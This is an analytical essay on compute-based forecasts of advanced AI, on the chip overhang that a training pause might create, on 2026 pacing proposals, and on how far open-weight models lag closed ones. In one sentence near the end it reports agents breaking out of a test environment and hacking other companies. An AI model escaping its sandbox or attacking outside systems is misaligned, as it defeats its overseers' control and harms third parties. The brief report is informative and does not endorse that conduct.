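Many forecasters estimate how much computation advanced AI will need, then work out when someone will be able to afford it. The date depends on three growth rates:

> effective computation = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Early forecasts relied almost entirely on computation per dollar. Later ones also accounted for spending and algorithmic progress, both of which have outpaced improvements in chips. The best-known forecast of the 2020s was roughly right about chip prices, but its date for advanced AI was still probably decades too late, mainly because it badly underestimated how fast algorithms would improve.

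### A human brain for $1,000

Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The retina processes about ten images a second, each with a million points. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions per point to detect an edge or a movement, so matching the retina takes 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS.

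He expected supercomputers to pass that mark within a decade, but thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to do what any person can do. Humanlike machines would make economic sense only when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance seemed to be doubling every 12 months, so he expected such machines in the 2020s.

The date when $1,000 buys 100 million MIPS depends heavily on how fast computing power per dollar doubles. Moravec put the best supercomputers of 1998 at a few million MIPS. If $20 million bought 3 million MIPS, $1,000 bought 150, and reaching 100 million takes about 19 doublings. That happens in 2017 if each doubling takes 12 months, and in 2027 if each takes 18 months, the pace he gives for the 1980s.

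Grace (2015) found that hardware prices in 2015 were still close to Moravec's graph. 100 million MIPS is about 43 trillion FLOP/s by the conversion Grace uses. An H100 at its 2025 price provides about 38 trillion 16-bit operations a second per $1,000, so hardware reached this level nearly when Moravec predicted, if 16-bit arithmetic counts. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* notes that by 2009 Moravec had become less optimistic and expected closing the gap to take another 20 to 30 years, apparently because he thought prices had been falling more slowly since 1990.

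The $1,000 condition was a weaker assumption. By AI Impacts' calculation, a $1,000 brain that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and an employer would pay far more than that. Grace expects someone would build such a machine by the time it cost $1 million, which is ten doublings earlier. Companies have since spent much more, including about $800 million on the hardware behind GPT-4. Moravec foresaw that large computers would do the training and cheap machines would run copies of the result, but he based his date on the price of the cheap machines.

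The inventor Ray Kurzweil made a similar argument in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). His *The Singularity is Near Appendix* puts the brain at 10¹⁶ calculations a second, or 10¹⁹ for a simulation that includes every neuron's behaviour in detail. He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations a second by around 2020, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Long Live AI* (2005). In 2025 the H100 provided about 1/260 of that speed per $1,000. The B300 provides about 1/23 of it, even at 4-bit precision, if the chip costs $32,000. If the H100's speed per dollar grows 41% a year, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁶ operations a second around 2041.

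Kurzweil's more famous date, 2045 for the "singularity", depends on prices falling at an accelerating rate. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his forecast, in which $1,000 buys 10¹⁷ calculations a second in the early 2030s and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, about as much as all living human brains combined. Speed per dollar would have to grow a billionfold in about 13 years, doubling every five months. Kurzweil's appendix derives the acceleration from a feedback loop in which knowledge makes computers faster, and faster computers, together with growing investment, produce more knowledge. In practice, speed per dollar has doubled every two to three years since 2006. Language models became useful long before brain-scale hardware cost $1,000 because companies were willing to pay for huge clusters.

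### Biological anchors

In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting Transformative AI From Biological Anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, rather than when it would be cheap to run. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined it as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She estimated the computation needed from several biological reference points, ranging from what a brain does in a lifetime to what all brains did over the course of evolution. She then made separate forecasts of the price of computation, spending and algorithmic progress.

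Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, written with the Forecasting Research Institute, compares her numbers with those of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, who took part in a tournament in 2022. The last column gives the measured rates from earlier sections:

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | +32% a year | +18% a year | +25% to 50% a year through 2025 |
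| Spending on the largest training run | $1 billion in 2025, then +32% a year | $35 million in 2024, then +9% a year | about 2.4× a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | +22% to 41% a year | +54% a year, for image recognition | about 2.5× to 3× a year |

With Cotra's inputs, the model gives a 46% chance that the necessary computation will be affordable by 2050, and her overall median date was also 2050. The superforecasters' inputs move the median to around 2090. (Few of them would accept that date, since their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was under 4%.)

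Cotra and the superforecasters disagree about chip prices, but this matters less than their disagreement about spending. Over 25 years, computation per dollar grows 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and about 70-fold at the superforecasters' rate, which differ by a factor of 15. Spending grows 1,000-fold at Cotra's rate and 8-fold at the superforecasters', which differ by a factor of about 130.

Cotra moved her median to 2040 in a 2022 update, partly because she had set the starting price of computation too high. Her reference chip was two to three times slower than the newer A100, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price she had used, and developers had learned to use about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third. Together these corrections lower the starting price by nearly a factor of ten, which brings the date forward by about three years at her assumed growth rates.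 Much of the remaining shift came from her new view that AI might only need to automate AI research to transform the economy.

Her new starting point was 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar in 2025. Hadshar concludes from an Epoch AI estimate that this was already too low by 2023, but that depends on which costs are included. By the earlier estimates, a dollar buys 1.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP if spent on H100s alone, and between 2.9 and 4.4 × 10¹⁸ if spent on Blackwell chips. Including servers, buildings and electricity lowers the H100 figure to about 0.65 × 10¹⁸, close to the superforecasters' 0.7. If effective computation grows about tenfold a year, the sixfold gap between this full-cost figure and her starting point changes the date by less than a year.

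Cotra's largest error was about algorithms, the input on which she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on the 44-fold fall in the computation needed to match AlexNet, roughly a halving every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't optimise directly for such a vague goal. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares her rate of algorithmic progress, about 30% a year, with a measured rate of 200%. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of 65. If computation per dollar grew by 40% a year instead of her 32%, the difference over five years would be only a factor of 1.3.

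The 200% figure is disputed. Whitfill's criticism of the historical data would lower the estimate of algorithmic progress to a doubling each year, which is still more than three times Cotra's rate.

Tom Davidson's 2023 model also assumed far too little growth in effective computation. According to *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, the model assumed growth of about 2.5 times a year, and the actual figure was about 12. Astral Codex Ten puts the assumed rate at 3.6 and the actual rate at 10.7. Replacing the model's rates with Epoch AI's moves its date for human-level AI from 2043 to 2030.

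Davidson treated spending more realistically than earlier forecasters. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, investment in his model grows at its existing rate until impressive demonstrations "wake up" investors, then surges. Cotra thought a company might be willing to spend $100 billion on a final training run by 2040. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that OpenAI's president has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on all its computation in 2026, triple the amount in 2025.

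*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* had objected more generally that Cotra gave a wide range for the computation needed but single guesses for prices, spending and algorithms, which made her final range of dates too narrow. That criticism has held up well. A range that reflected the uncertainty about algorithmic progress would have given much more weight to dates around 2030.

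### Can spending make up for slow chips?

In some forecasts, including Moravec's, the date depends on the price of running the AI system. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) ask when AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Slow hardware progress is one of their main reasons for expecting this to happen late. A developer can pay for a larger training run, but spending more doesn't make each hour of an AI worker's time cheaper.

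Chip prices therefore deserve more weight in this forecast than in Cotra's. But better algorithms and software can also lower the cost of an hour of AI labour, and they were the main reason the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with open-weight models fell so quickly. Benchmarks are much easier than most jobs, so that fall doesn't refute Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but it weakens any argument that slow hardware progress alone will keep AI labour expensive.

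### Counting chips instead of dollars

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, starts from what factories can produce. He measures computing power in H100-equivalents and expects the world's stock to grow from 10 million in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027:

> growth in the stock (2.25× a year) ≈ chip efficiency (1.35×) × chip production (1.65×)

"Efficiency" here means speed per unit of silicon area. Dean expected Nvidia's Rubin chip to be six times as fast as the H100 but to use 2.4 times as much silicon, which would make it only 2.5 times as efficient.

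He expected production capacity for advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory to double each year, but lowered this to 1.65 times because taller memory stacks and more complicated packages are harder to make. He thought processor wafers wouldn't limit AI chip production until after 2027, when its growth might slow to 1.25 times a year. This fits what happened in 2025, when AI chips used most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging but few of its most advanced processor dies.

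Dean also assumed that the leading AI company's share of the world's computation would grow by a factor of 1.5 each year, so the company's total computation would grow by a factor of about 3.4 each year. Measured in logarithms, a quarter of this growth comes from more efficient chips. The rest comes from making more chips and from the company getting a larger share of them.

So far computation has grown slightly faster than Dean expected. The combined rated speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and Epoch AI expects about fourfold growth at the leading companies in 2026. OpenAI's internal forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2027 is in line with his forecast of 10 gigawatts for the leading company. The predicted dates for advanced AI have slipped, though, and a shortage of computation can't easily explain the delay. *Grading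 AI 2027's 2025 predictions* describes a slower version of the scenario in which the takeoff to superintelligence runs from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

Dean's price forecasts were less accurate. He expected the cost of owning one H100-equivalent to fall from $40,000 in 2024 to $25,000 in 2025, $20,000 in 2026 and $15,000 in 2027. The forecast drop in 2025 is consistent with the arrival of Blackwell, but memory and rental prices rose steeply in 2026. He correctly identified memory as a bottleneck, but he treated it as a limit on how many chips the industry could make and didn't foresee its effect on their price.

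### A thousand times more training compute

A simple test shows how much the price of computation matters to dates like these. Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 1,000 times as much computation as today's largest:

> years needed = ln(1,000) ÷ [ln(spending growth) + ln(price-performance growth)]

If spending grows 2.4 times a year and price-performance 1.4 times, this takes 5.7 years. If price-performance stops improving, it takes 7.9 years. If spending stops growing and price-performance continues to improve, it takes 20.5 years. The same formula gives the time for other combinations:

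| Spending growth | Price-performance flat | +10% a year | +26% a year | +40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4× a year | 7.9 years | 7.1 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| 1.32× a year (Cotra, after 2025) | 24.9 years | 18.5 | 13.6 | 11.3 |
| Flat | never | 72.5 years | 29.9 | 20.5 |

Chip prices matter most once spending stops growing. If price-performance growth falls from 40% to 10%, the training run is delayed by 1.4 years when spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, by about seven years at Cotra's rate of spending growth, and by 52 years when spending is flat.

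Spending will have to slow at some point. According to Denain and Wu's figures, OpenAI spent roughly $480 million on final training runs in 2024. Using 1,000 times as much computation would cost about $70 billion in the 5.7-year case and $480 billion if price-performance stayed flat. No company has shown that it could finance the larger sum.

Suppose instead that spending on final runs grows 2.4 times a year but stops at 100 times the 2024 level, or $48 billion. Improvements in price-performance then have to supply the remaining factor of ten, which would take 6.8 years at 40% a year, 10 years at 26% and 24 years at 10%. Chip prices have little effect on a forecast unless it puts the arrival of advanced AI after budgets stop growing.

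Better algorithms would shorten all these times. If efficiency also triples each year, a 1,000-fold increase in effective computation takes 3.0 years in the main case, 3.5 with flat price-performance and 4.8 with flat spending. But those figures assume that algorithms keep improving at the same pace even if researchers have less computation for experiments.

### If computation grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make the opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress depends on computation for experiments. They forecast METR's time horizon, the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. With the coefficients they estimate or cite, their model is:

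> growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + 0.95 × growth in experimental compute)

All the rates are continuous. The second term is the contribution of better algorithms, which in the model depends on the compute spent finding them. If training and experimental compute both grow half as fast, so does the time horizon.

To test part of this, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, which share the same training methods. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after they corrected for models trained with an inefficient ratio of data to size. But the test covers only two families, and the line bends slightly downward at the top.

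Whitfill and colleagues base their forecast on OpenAI's projections of its spending on computation, which imply that growth will slow from about 2028. In their forecast, models reach a one-month time horizon in 2033, instead of in 2029 as the old trend suggests. If models must complete tasks 80% of the time, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

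The delay could be longer if the slight bend in the data is real, in which case even a one-week horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two. Adding researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth in computation still slows growth in the time horizon by 45% instead of 50%. A more serious objection is that the model assumes AI can't speed up software research without more computation. If the software feedback loop becomes strong enough, the delays could be much shorter or disappear.

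The same proportional rule links chip prices to the pace of AI progress. If the time horizon now doubles every seven months, with spending growing 2.4 times a year and price-performance 1.4 times, the doubling time would lengthen to nearly 10 months if price-performance stopped improving, or to about 25 months if spending stopped growing instead. Both figures would be shorter if the starting trend were faster. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) uses a doubling time of 170 days, which puts month-long tasks at 80% reliability about four years away, roughly when its author expects growth in computation to start slowing.

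In a 2024 study of whether scaling can continue through 2030, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be physically feasible by the end of the decade, with power and chip manufacturing as the tightest constraints. At the full H100 cost worked out earlier, that run would cost about $310 billion. If all costs fell in line with the three cases for 2030 in the section on future costs, it would cost about $190 billion, $100 billion or $50 billion. Whether anyone pays for such a run could therefore depend on chip prices, even if the industry is able to supply it.

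### The price rises of 2026

None of these forecasts explicitly includes the price rises of 2026. Whitfill and colleagues convert OpenAI's planned spending into operations by assuming that computation per dollar keeps improving at its 2018–2025 rate. But the price of one-year H100 contracts rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. If OpenAI had to pay 38% more for computation than they assumed, the same budget would buy 28% less of it.

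Forecasts of physical capacity can account for the memory shortage behind those prices without predicting the prices themselves. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* cites a newer estimate from the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, of 300 gigawatts of AI computing by 2030, and extends it to 373 gigawatts in 2031. It calculates that the world's EUV machines could in theory support 780 to 870 gigawatts of new AI computing by then, but expects memory and packaging to keep actual production much lower.

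A single price rise causes only a short delay when budgets are growing fast. In the 1,000-fold test, a permanent 38% increase in the cost of computation delays the run by about three months if spending otherwise grows 2.4-fold a year and price-performance grows 1.4-fold. If spending is flat, the delay is about a year.

The largest developers may have avoided much of the increase, because they own many of their chips or rent them on long contracts. OpenAI's spending was due to triple in 2026, and Epoch AI expected computing capacity at the leading companies to grow about fourfold. Together, these figures would mean about a third more capacity per dollar than the year before. However, Epoch AI based its fourfold estimate partly on the assumption that chips would keep improving in price and energy efficiency, so the estimate isn't evidence that they did.

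## Would cheaper chips cause a jump in AI after a pause?

Cheaper chips would probably cause a modest jump in AI after a pause. If developers stopped training larger models for two years while spending on chips stayed constant, they would finish the pause with about four times as much computing power. The largest training runs normally grow by that much in a year. Most of the increase would come from having more chips, not from each dollar buying more computing power.

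### Two kinds of overhang

AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines a hardware overhang as a situation in which developers could use large amounts of computing hardware for powerful AI as soon as they had the software. An overhang can arise without anyone holding AI back, if the software takes longer to develop than the hardware. It can also arise if developers deliberately pause AI development while chips accumulate.

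*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examines what happens if the software for human-level AI arrives well after the hardware to run it becomes affordable. Moravec and others had argued that human-level AI would follow within a few decades of cheap brain-scale hardware. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime. If the software arrives 20 years after the hardware becomes affordable, and computation per dollar grows 26% a year, a budget that could have run one copy of the AI at the start can run about 100 by the end, so there would be many copies of the first human-level AI almost immediately. If the software came early, each copy would be expensive and the number of copies could grow only as fast as the hardware allowed. Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), concludes that an early singularity (runaway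 progress driven by AI itself) would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed hardware overhang in *Superintelligence* (2014) when considering how abruptly AI might overtake people, a question about what happens after human-level AI exists. *Taboo “compute overhang”*, a forum post, distinguishes that kind of overhang from one that exists before human-level AI, when someone could invent the crucial algorithm while training runs are still smaller than the largest developers can manage.

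There is some slack of this kind today. OpenAI spent 9.6% of its 2024 research computing budget on final training runs, so putting the whole budget into one run would have made that run about ten times as large. But for most of 2026, few AI chips were idle, which is partly why chip rents rose so much.

### The argument against slowing down

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the idea in 2023 to argue for building advanced AI early. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, he wrote that shorter timelines seemed more likely to lead to a slower takeoff "due to less of a compute overhang". Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. With fewer chips in the world, each improvement would be smaller, and people would have longer to find and fix problems before the next one.

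*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* says that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge the overhang, because chips would keep improving and accumulating while the runs stayed small. It also argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it could be worth giving up some time now to have more during takeoff.

*Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* argues that Altman's plans to expand the chip supply fit badly with his argument. In a later comment, its author added that OpenAI secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. Altman could reply that chips don't pile up if developers use them as they arrive. That is a fair answer about pauses, but more chips would still let a company run more copies of the first human-level AI, the situation Shulman and Sandberg described.

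### How much computing power would pile up?

Epoch AI estimates that the amount of computation a dollar spent on chips buys grew 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, a dollar would buy about 2.2 times as much computation after two years and 3.3 times as much after three. If growth slows to 26% a year, it would buy about 1.6 times as much after two years and 2.0 times as much after three.

A lower price can't cause a sudden jump by itself, because someone still has to make the chips. What developers can use on the day a pause ends is the stock they have already bought:

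> stock after the pause = stock at the start + sum over the pause of (spending × computation per dollar at the time)

The quarterly sales figures from Epoch AI give a starting point. The chips sold from 2023 to 2025 have as much computing power as about 22 million H100s, and 5.4 million of those were sold in the last quarter alone. A year of sales at that rate would nearly double the stock, even if chips didn't improve and spending didn't grow. The table shows how the stock would grow during a pause that began at the end of 2025:

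| Yearly spending on chips | Price-performance | Stock after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the late-2025 rate | +49% a year | 2.5× | 3.8× |
| Late-2025 rate | Flat | 3.0× | 3.9× |
| Late-2025 rate | +49% a year | 4.0× | 6.7× |
| Growing 56% a year, as in 2025 | Flat | 4.2× | 7.1× |
| Growing 56% a year, as in 2025 | +49% a year | 6.1× | 14× |

With constant spending, the stock grows fourfold in two years, compared with threefold if price-performance doesn't improve. On a logarithmic scale, buying more chips accounts for nearly four-fifths of the increase and better price-performance for just over a fifth. The share from price-performance is small because only the chips bought on the last day of the pause get the full 2.2-fold improvement. After three years, that share rises to a bit over a quarter.

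These figures leave out chips sold before 2023 and chips that wear out. They also count the newest chips at their 4-bit speed, which overstates what those chips can do in training. However, the combined rated speed of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026. Two years at that pace would multiply the stock by 6.8, slightly more than in the table's last row.

Training compute has grown 4.2-fold a year, so two years without a pause would have made training runs about 18 times as large. A developer with a constant share of the world's chips could do a training run four times as large when the pause ended. The overhang would therefore make up for about one of the two lost years of growth in training compute.

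The effect on what AI can do would probably be smaller still. In the model that Whitfill and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizon, four times as much training compute makes the horizon about 1.9 times as long. If developers also have four times as much compute for experiments, and enough time to use it, the horizon becomes about 3.4 times as long. In two ordinary years, it would become about 11 times as long if it doubled every seven months.

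### Is the lost time worth more than the time gained?

Suppose the fourfold increase goes into a single three-month training run. Without the pause, developers would have spent about 12 months reaching the same scale through a series of slightly larger models. With the pause, researchers therefore get 24 extra months with the existing models but lose 9 months with the intermediate ones. The pause does harm on balance only if a month with the intermediate models is worth more than about 2.7 months with the existing ones.

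Cheaper chips could cause a jump in AI after a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that pausing in 2023 made little sense because studying the models of the time would have taught researchers little about dangerous ones. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If a few years made that much difference, one more year could also matter a lot, especially if AI were about to take over AI research. The risk of such a jump is therefore a better argument for choosing when to pause than for never pausing.

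### Experiments and experience

Chips are only part of what developers need. Researchers limited to small training runs might miss algorithmic gains that appear only in large ones. Operating a larger cluster also takes practice, since more chips mean more frequent failures. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would have a failure about every 50 minutes. A team that hadn't run a large training job for two years would probably waste some of its new computing power at first.

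This reply is weaker if the pause covers only large training runs. If small experiments kept algorithms improving at their recent pace for two years, developers would need only a sixth to a ninth as much computation for the same result. That is a larger gain than the fourfold increase in chips. Even a ban on all research computing would not prevent all progress. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* warns that companies might generate training data in advance, and that people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently.

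### Would companies keep buying chips?

A pause might also shrink the overhang by reducing investment. AI companies pay for much of the new chip manufacturing capacity, and they would have less reason to order chips if they couldn't train larger models. If spending halved at the start of the pause, the stock would grow 2.5-fold in two years instead of fourfold.

But companies could use the freed chips to serve customers. Demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, so customers might absorb the extra supply for a while. Their demand would probably grow more slowly without better models, and factories already under construction would keep adding capacity. Investment would therefore respond much more to a five-year pause than to a two-year one.

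A fall in demand would instead lower prices. If Nvidia had to halve its prices, developers could buy twice as many chips for the same money when the pause ended. But they couldn't get them all at once, because in the constant-spending case, the next six months of production would add only about 30% to the stock.

### Rules that cover chips

Governments could restrict chips as well as training. In Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, factories would sell chips only to licensed customers. Inspectors would also look for existing chips, and the group estimates that they could find 98.5% of them, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The remaining 1.5% of the stock at the end of 2025 would be about 330,000 H100s. In theory, that is enough for 13 simultaneous training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, though hidden chips would be hard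 to connect into large clusters. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes an example treaty, also discusses how to locate existing chips and would introduce its measures in stages.

The length of the delay matters a great deal. In AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the two governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Over those ten years, the computation a dollar buys would increase 10-fold if it grew 26% a year and 54-fold if it grew 49% a year. The group calls unused computing power "dry tinder" that could produce a very fast takeoff if the agreement collapsed. It therefore proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which each side could destroy the other's chips. In the scenario, existing chips are also modified so that they can run models but not train them, which would let people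 keep using AI without adding as much to the overhang.

Another option is to lift the limits gradually. If a regulator let the largest permitted training run double every six months after a two-year pause, developers would take a year to use a fourfold overhang. This costs much less than destroying chips, but it works only if the pause ends as planned. If one country withdraws, its developers can use all their chips immediately.

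### The pacing proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, calls for "technical and governance tools" but does not specify limits on chip production. Altman had also become more open to slowing down, telling a podcast that companies might have to pace development to give society time to adapt (Axios, 2026, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

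The AI Futures Project responded to the letter with options for the United States acting alone. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Chips would stay in use and keep earning money, so the rule would do little to discourage companies from buying more. If the rule ended suddenly and a company moved half its chips to capabilities research, that research would get ten times as much computing power without any new chips. The group thinks China would catch up about a year after the US stopped, so an American pause could last only about that long. Over a year, the amount of computing power a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, and the total stock of computing power grows about 2.2-fold if spending is constant.

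Amodei's September essay proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordination among democratic countries on safety standards and the rate of progress, and then global coordination. None of these steps limits total chip production. He does support restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That could reduce the overhang in China, but chips would keep accumulating in the United States.

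Amodei's November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), takes the same approach and calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he would rather have regulators block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching safety improvements than cap computing power. One advantage of a threshold over a cap is that it still applies if better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips. But a company that waits below the threshold can keep buying chips, so the overhang grows until regulators let the company continue.

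A freeze on building data centres in the United States would directly limit how many chips American companies could run there, but not how many they could store or use abroad. A senior House Democrat called for such a freeze at a hearing in June, according to *AI Tech Brief*. Josh Gottheimer, a moderate Democrat, has argued that the country needs to keep building to stay ahead.

### What the short pauses can show

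Altman said OpenAI paused its model training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July and hacked other companies. Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, from November 2026 to January 2027. It said the delay was to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended), and it continued smaller research projects, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

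These pauses are too short to test the overhang argument. In six weeks, the amount of computation a dollar buys rises about 5% at the 2023–2025 rate, and the world's stock of chips grows about 12% at its latest rate. Even if Anthropic's next model is far better than its last, nobody could attribute the difference to so little extra hardware. The delay also applies to only one company while its competitors continue, and it is too short to change plans for factories that take years to build.

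Rents for the newest chips fell in November, but higher borrowing costs, unfinished data centres and new export controls explain the drop at least as well as the pauses do. If companies came to expect long limits on training, chip orders for 2028 and later would be better evidence of whether pacing discourages investment.

The pauses can show how companies use the time. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It is also testing a 14-day wait after training before it uses a leading model to improve the next generation, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least roughly 60 to 90 days. If researchers find serious problems during those waits, that would be evidence that extra time with existing models is valuable. Deciding whether to pause for longer requires weighing that value against the overhang the pause would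 create.

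## Who gains access to advanced AI as computation gets cheaper?

As computation gets cheaper, more developers can afford to train a model of any given ability, but the biggest spenders usually reach each new level of ability first. Most people use models that someone else has trained rather than waiting for training to get cheaper. The best models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones by three to ten months, and cheaper chips explain only a small part of why that lag is so short.

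### Access and performance

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the effect of falling costs with a simple chain:

> money → operations (set by hardware price-performance) → model performance (set by algorithms)

A dollar buys more computation each year, and better algorithms need less computation to reach the same performance. A developer who wants a fixed level of performance therefore needs less money each year, while a developer with a fixed budget gets better performance. "Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" calls the falling cost the access effect and the improving performance the performance effect.

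The access effect has been strong in image recognition. Training a network to 93% accuracy on ImageNet cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, a 200-fold drop. Hardware improving 1.4-fold a year would have cut the cost only about fourfold over those four years.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today, and a smaller developer has $1 million:

> years until the run costs a hundredth as much = ln(100) ÷ ln(yearly improvement)

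If only hardware improves, by a factor of 1.4 a year, the smaller developer has to wait about 14 years. If algorithms also improve by a factor of 3 a year, the wait falls to just over 3 years.

The leader will have moved on by then. If its spending grows 2.4-fold a year, it will be spending about $1.7 billion on a run when the smaller developer finally trains the original model. How far one developer trails another depends on the ratio of their budgets:

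> lag in years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(yearly growth in the leader's effective computation)

Effective computation at the frontier has grown roughly tenfold a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget should therefore trail by about a year, and one with a hundredth by about two. If a trailing developer's budget stays flat, its lag grows by four to five months each year.

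### When do leaders keep their advantage?

Leaders lose their advantage when extra performance stops being useful. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a larger budget now brings almost no improvement, and anyone can match the best programs. A voice-controlled device that needs to recognise only a few commands has a similar limit on useful performance. The first company to reach that limit may still keep its customers, for example by building the model into products they already use.

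In other markets, a small lead is worth a lot. A trading firm profits from being slightly faster than its rivals, and a lawyer only has to make a better case than the opponent. In these markets, cheaper computation improves everyone's models without changing who wins. Leaders also gain when an ability appears fairly suddenly as models get larger, because nobody else can offer it until costs fall further.

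In the basic model, everyone benefits equally from better chips and algorithms, which probably understates the leaders' advantage. OpenAI published the architecture, data and methods of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of those details for GPT-4 in 2023. Google also avoids paying Nvidia's margin by using its own TPUs.

The model also initially assumes that developers can use only what they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues later drop this assumption, which matters more than the others. A company with no training budget can pay for access to a leading model, or download an open-weight one and run it on rented chips. Benchmark prices from Gundlach and colleagues show that this kind of access has become cheaper much faster than chips have.

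### How far behind are open models?

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched today's best open-weight model. Epoch AI does this with its Capabilities Index, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, does it for hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

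| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, late 2025 | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| The same, on public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| The same, on private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
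| Models on one gaming GPU and the frontier, August 2025 | 6 to 12 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese and American models, since 2023 | 7 months on average | Epoch AI |

The difference between public and private benchmark results suggests that developers of open models tune them, deliberately or not, to well-known tests. But the private figure may be a bit too high, because people who run private tests often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and some of those companies may run the models badly.

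By the formula above, a developer four months behind the leader has about half the leader's effective computation, and one ten months behind has about a seventh. Actual budgets are further apart. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai) combined, so by that formula those two should have trailed by more than a year. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on the index, according to Epoch AI. GPT-5 had scored 150 five months earlier with roughly 11 times the training compute, although the estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative.

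Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks at three ways that developers with less computing power might close such a gap, including inventing better algorithms and copying the leaders' methods. Leaders have an advantage in inventing algorithms because they can run more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, even after adjusting for living costs. Copying can work quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. But leaders can also copy, especially from open models.

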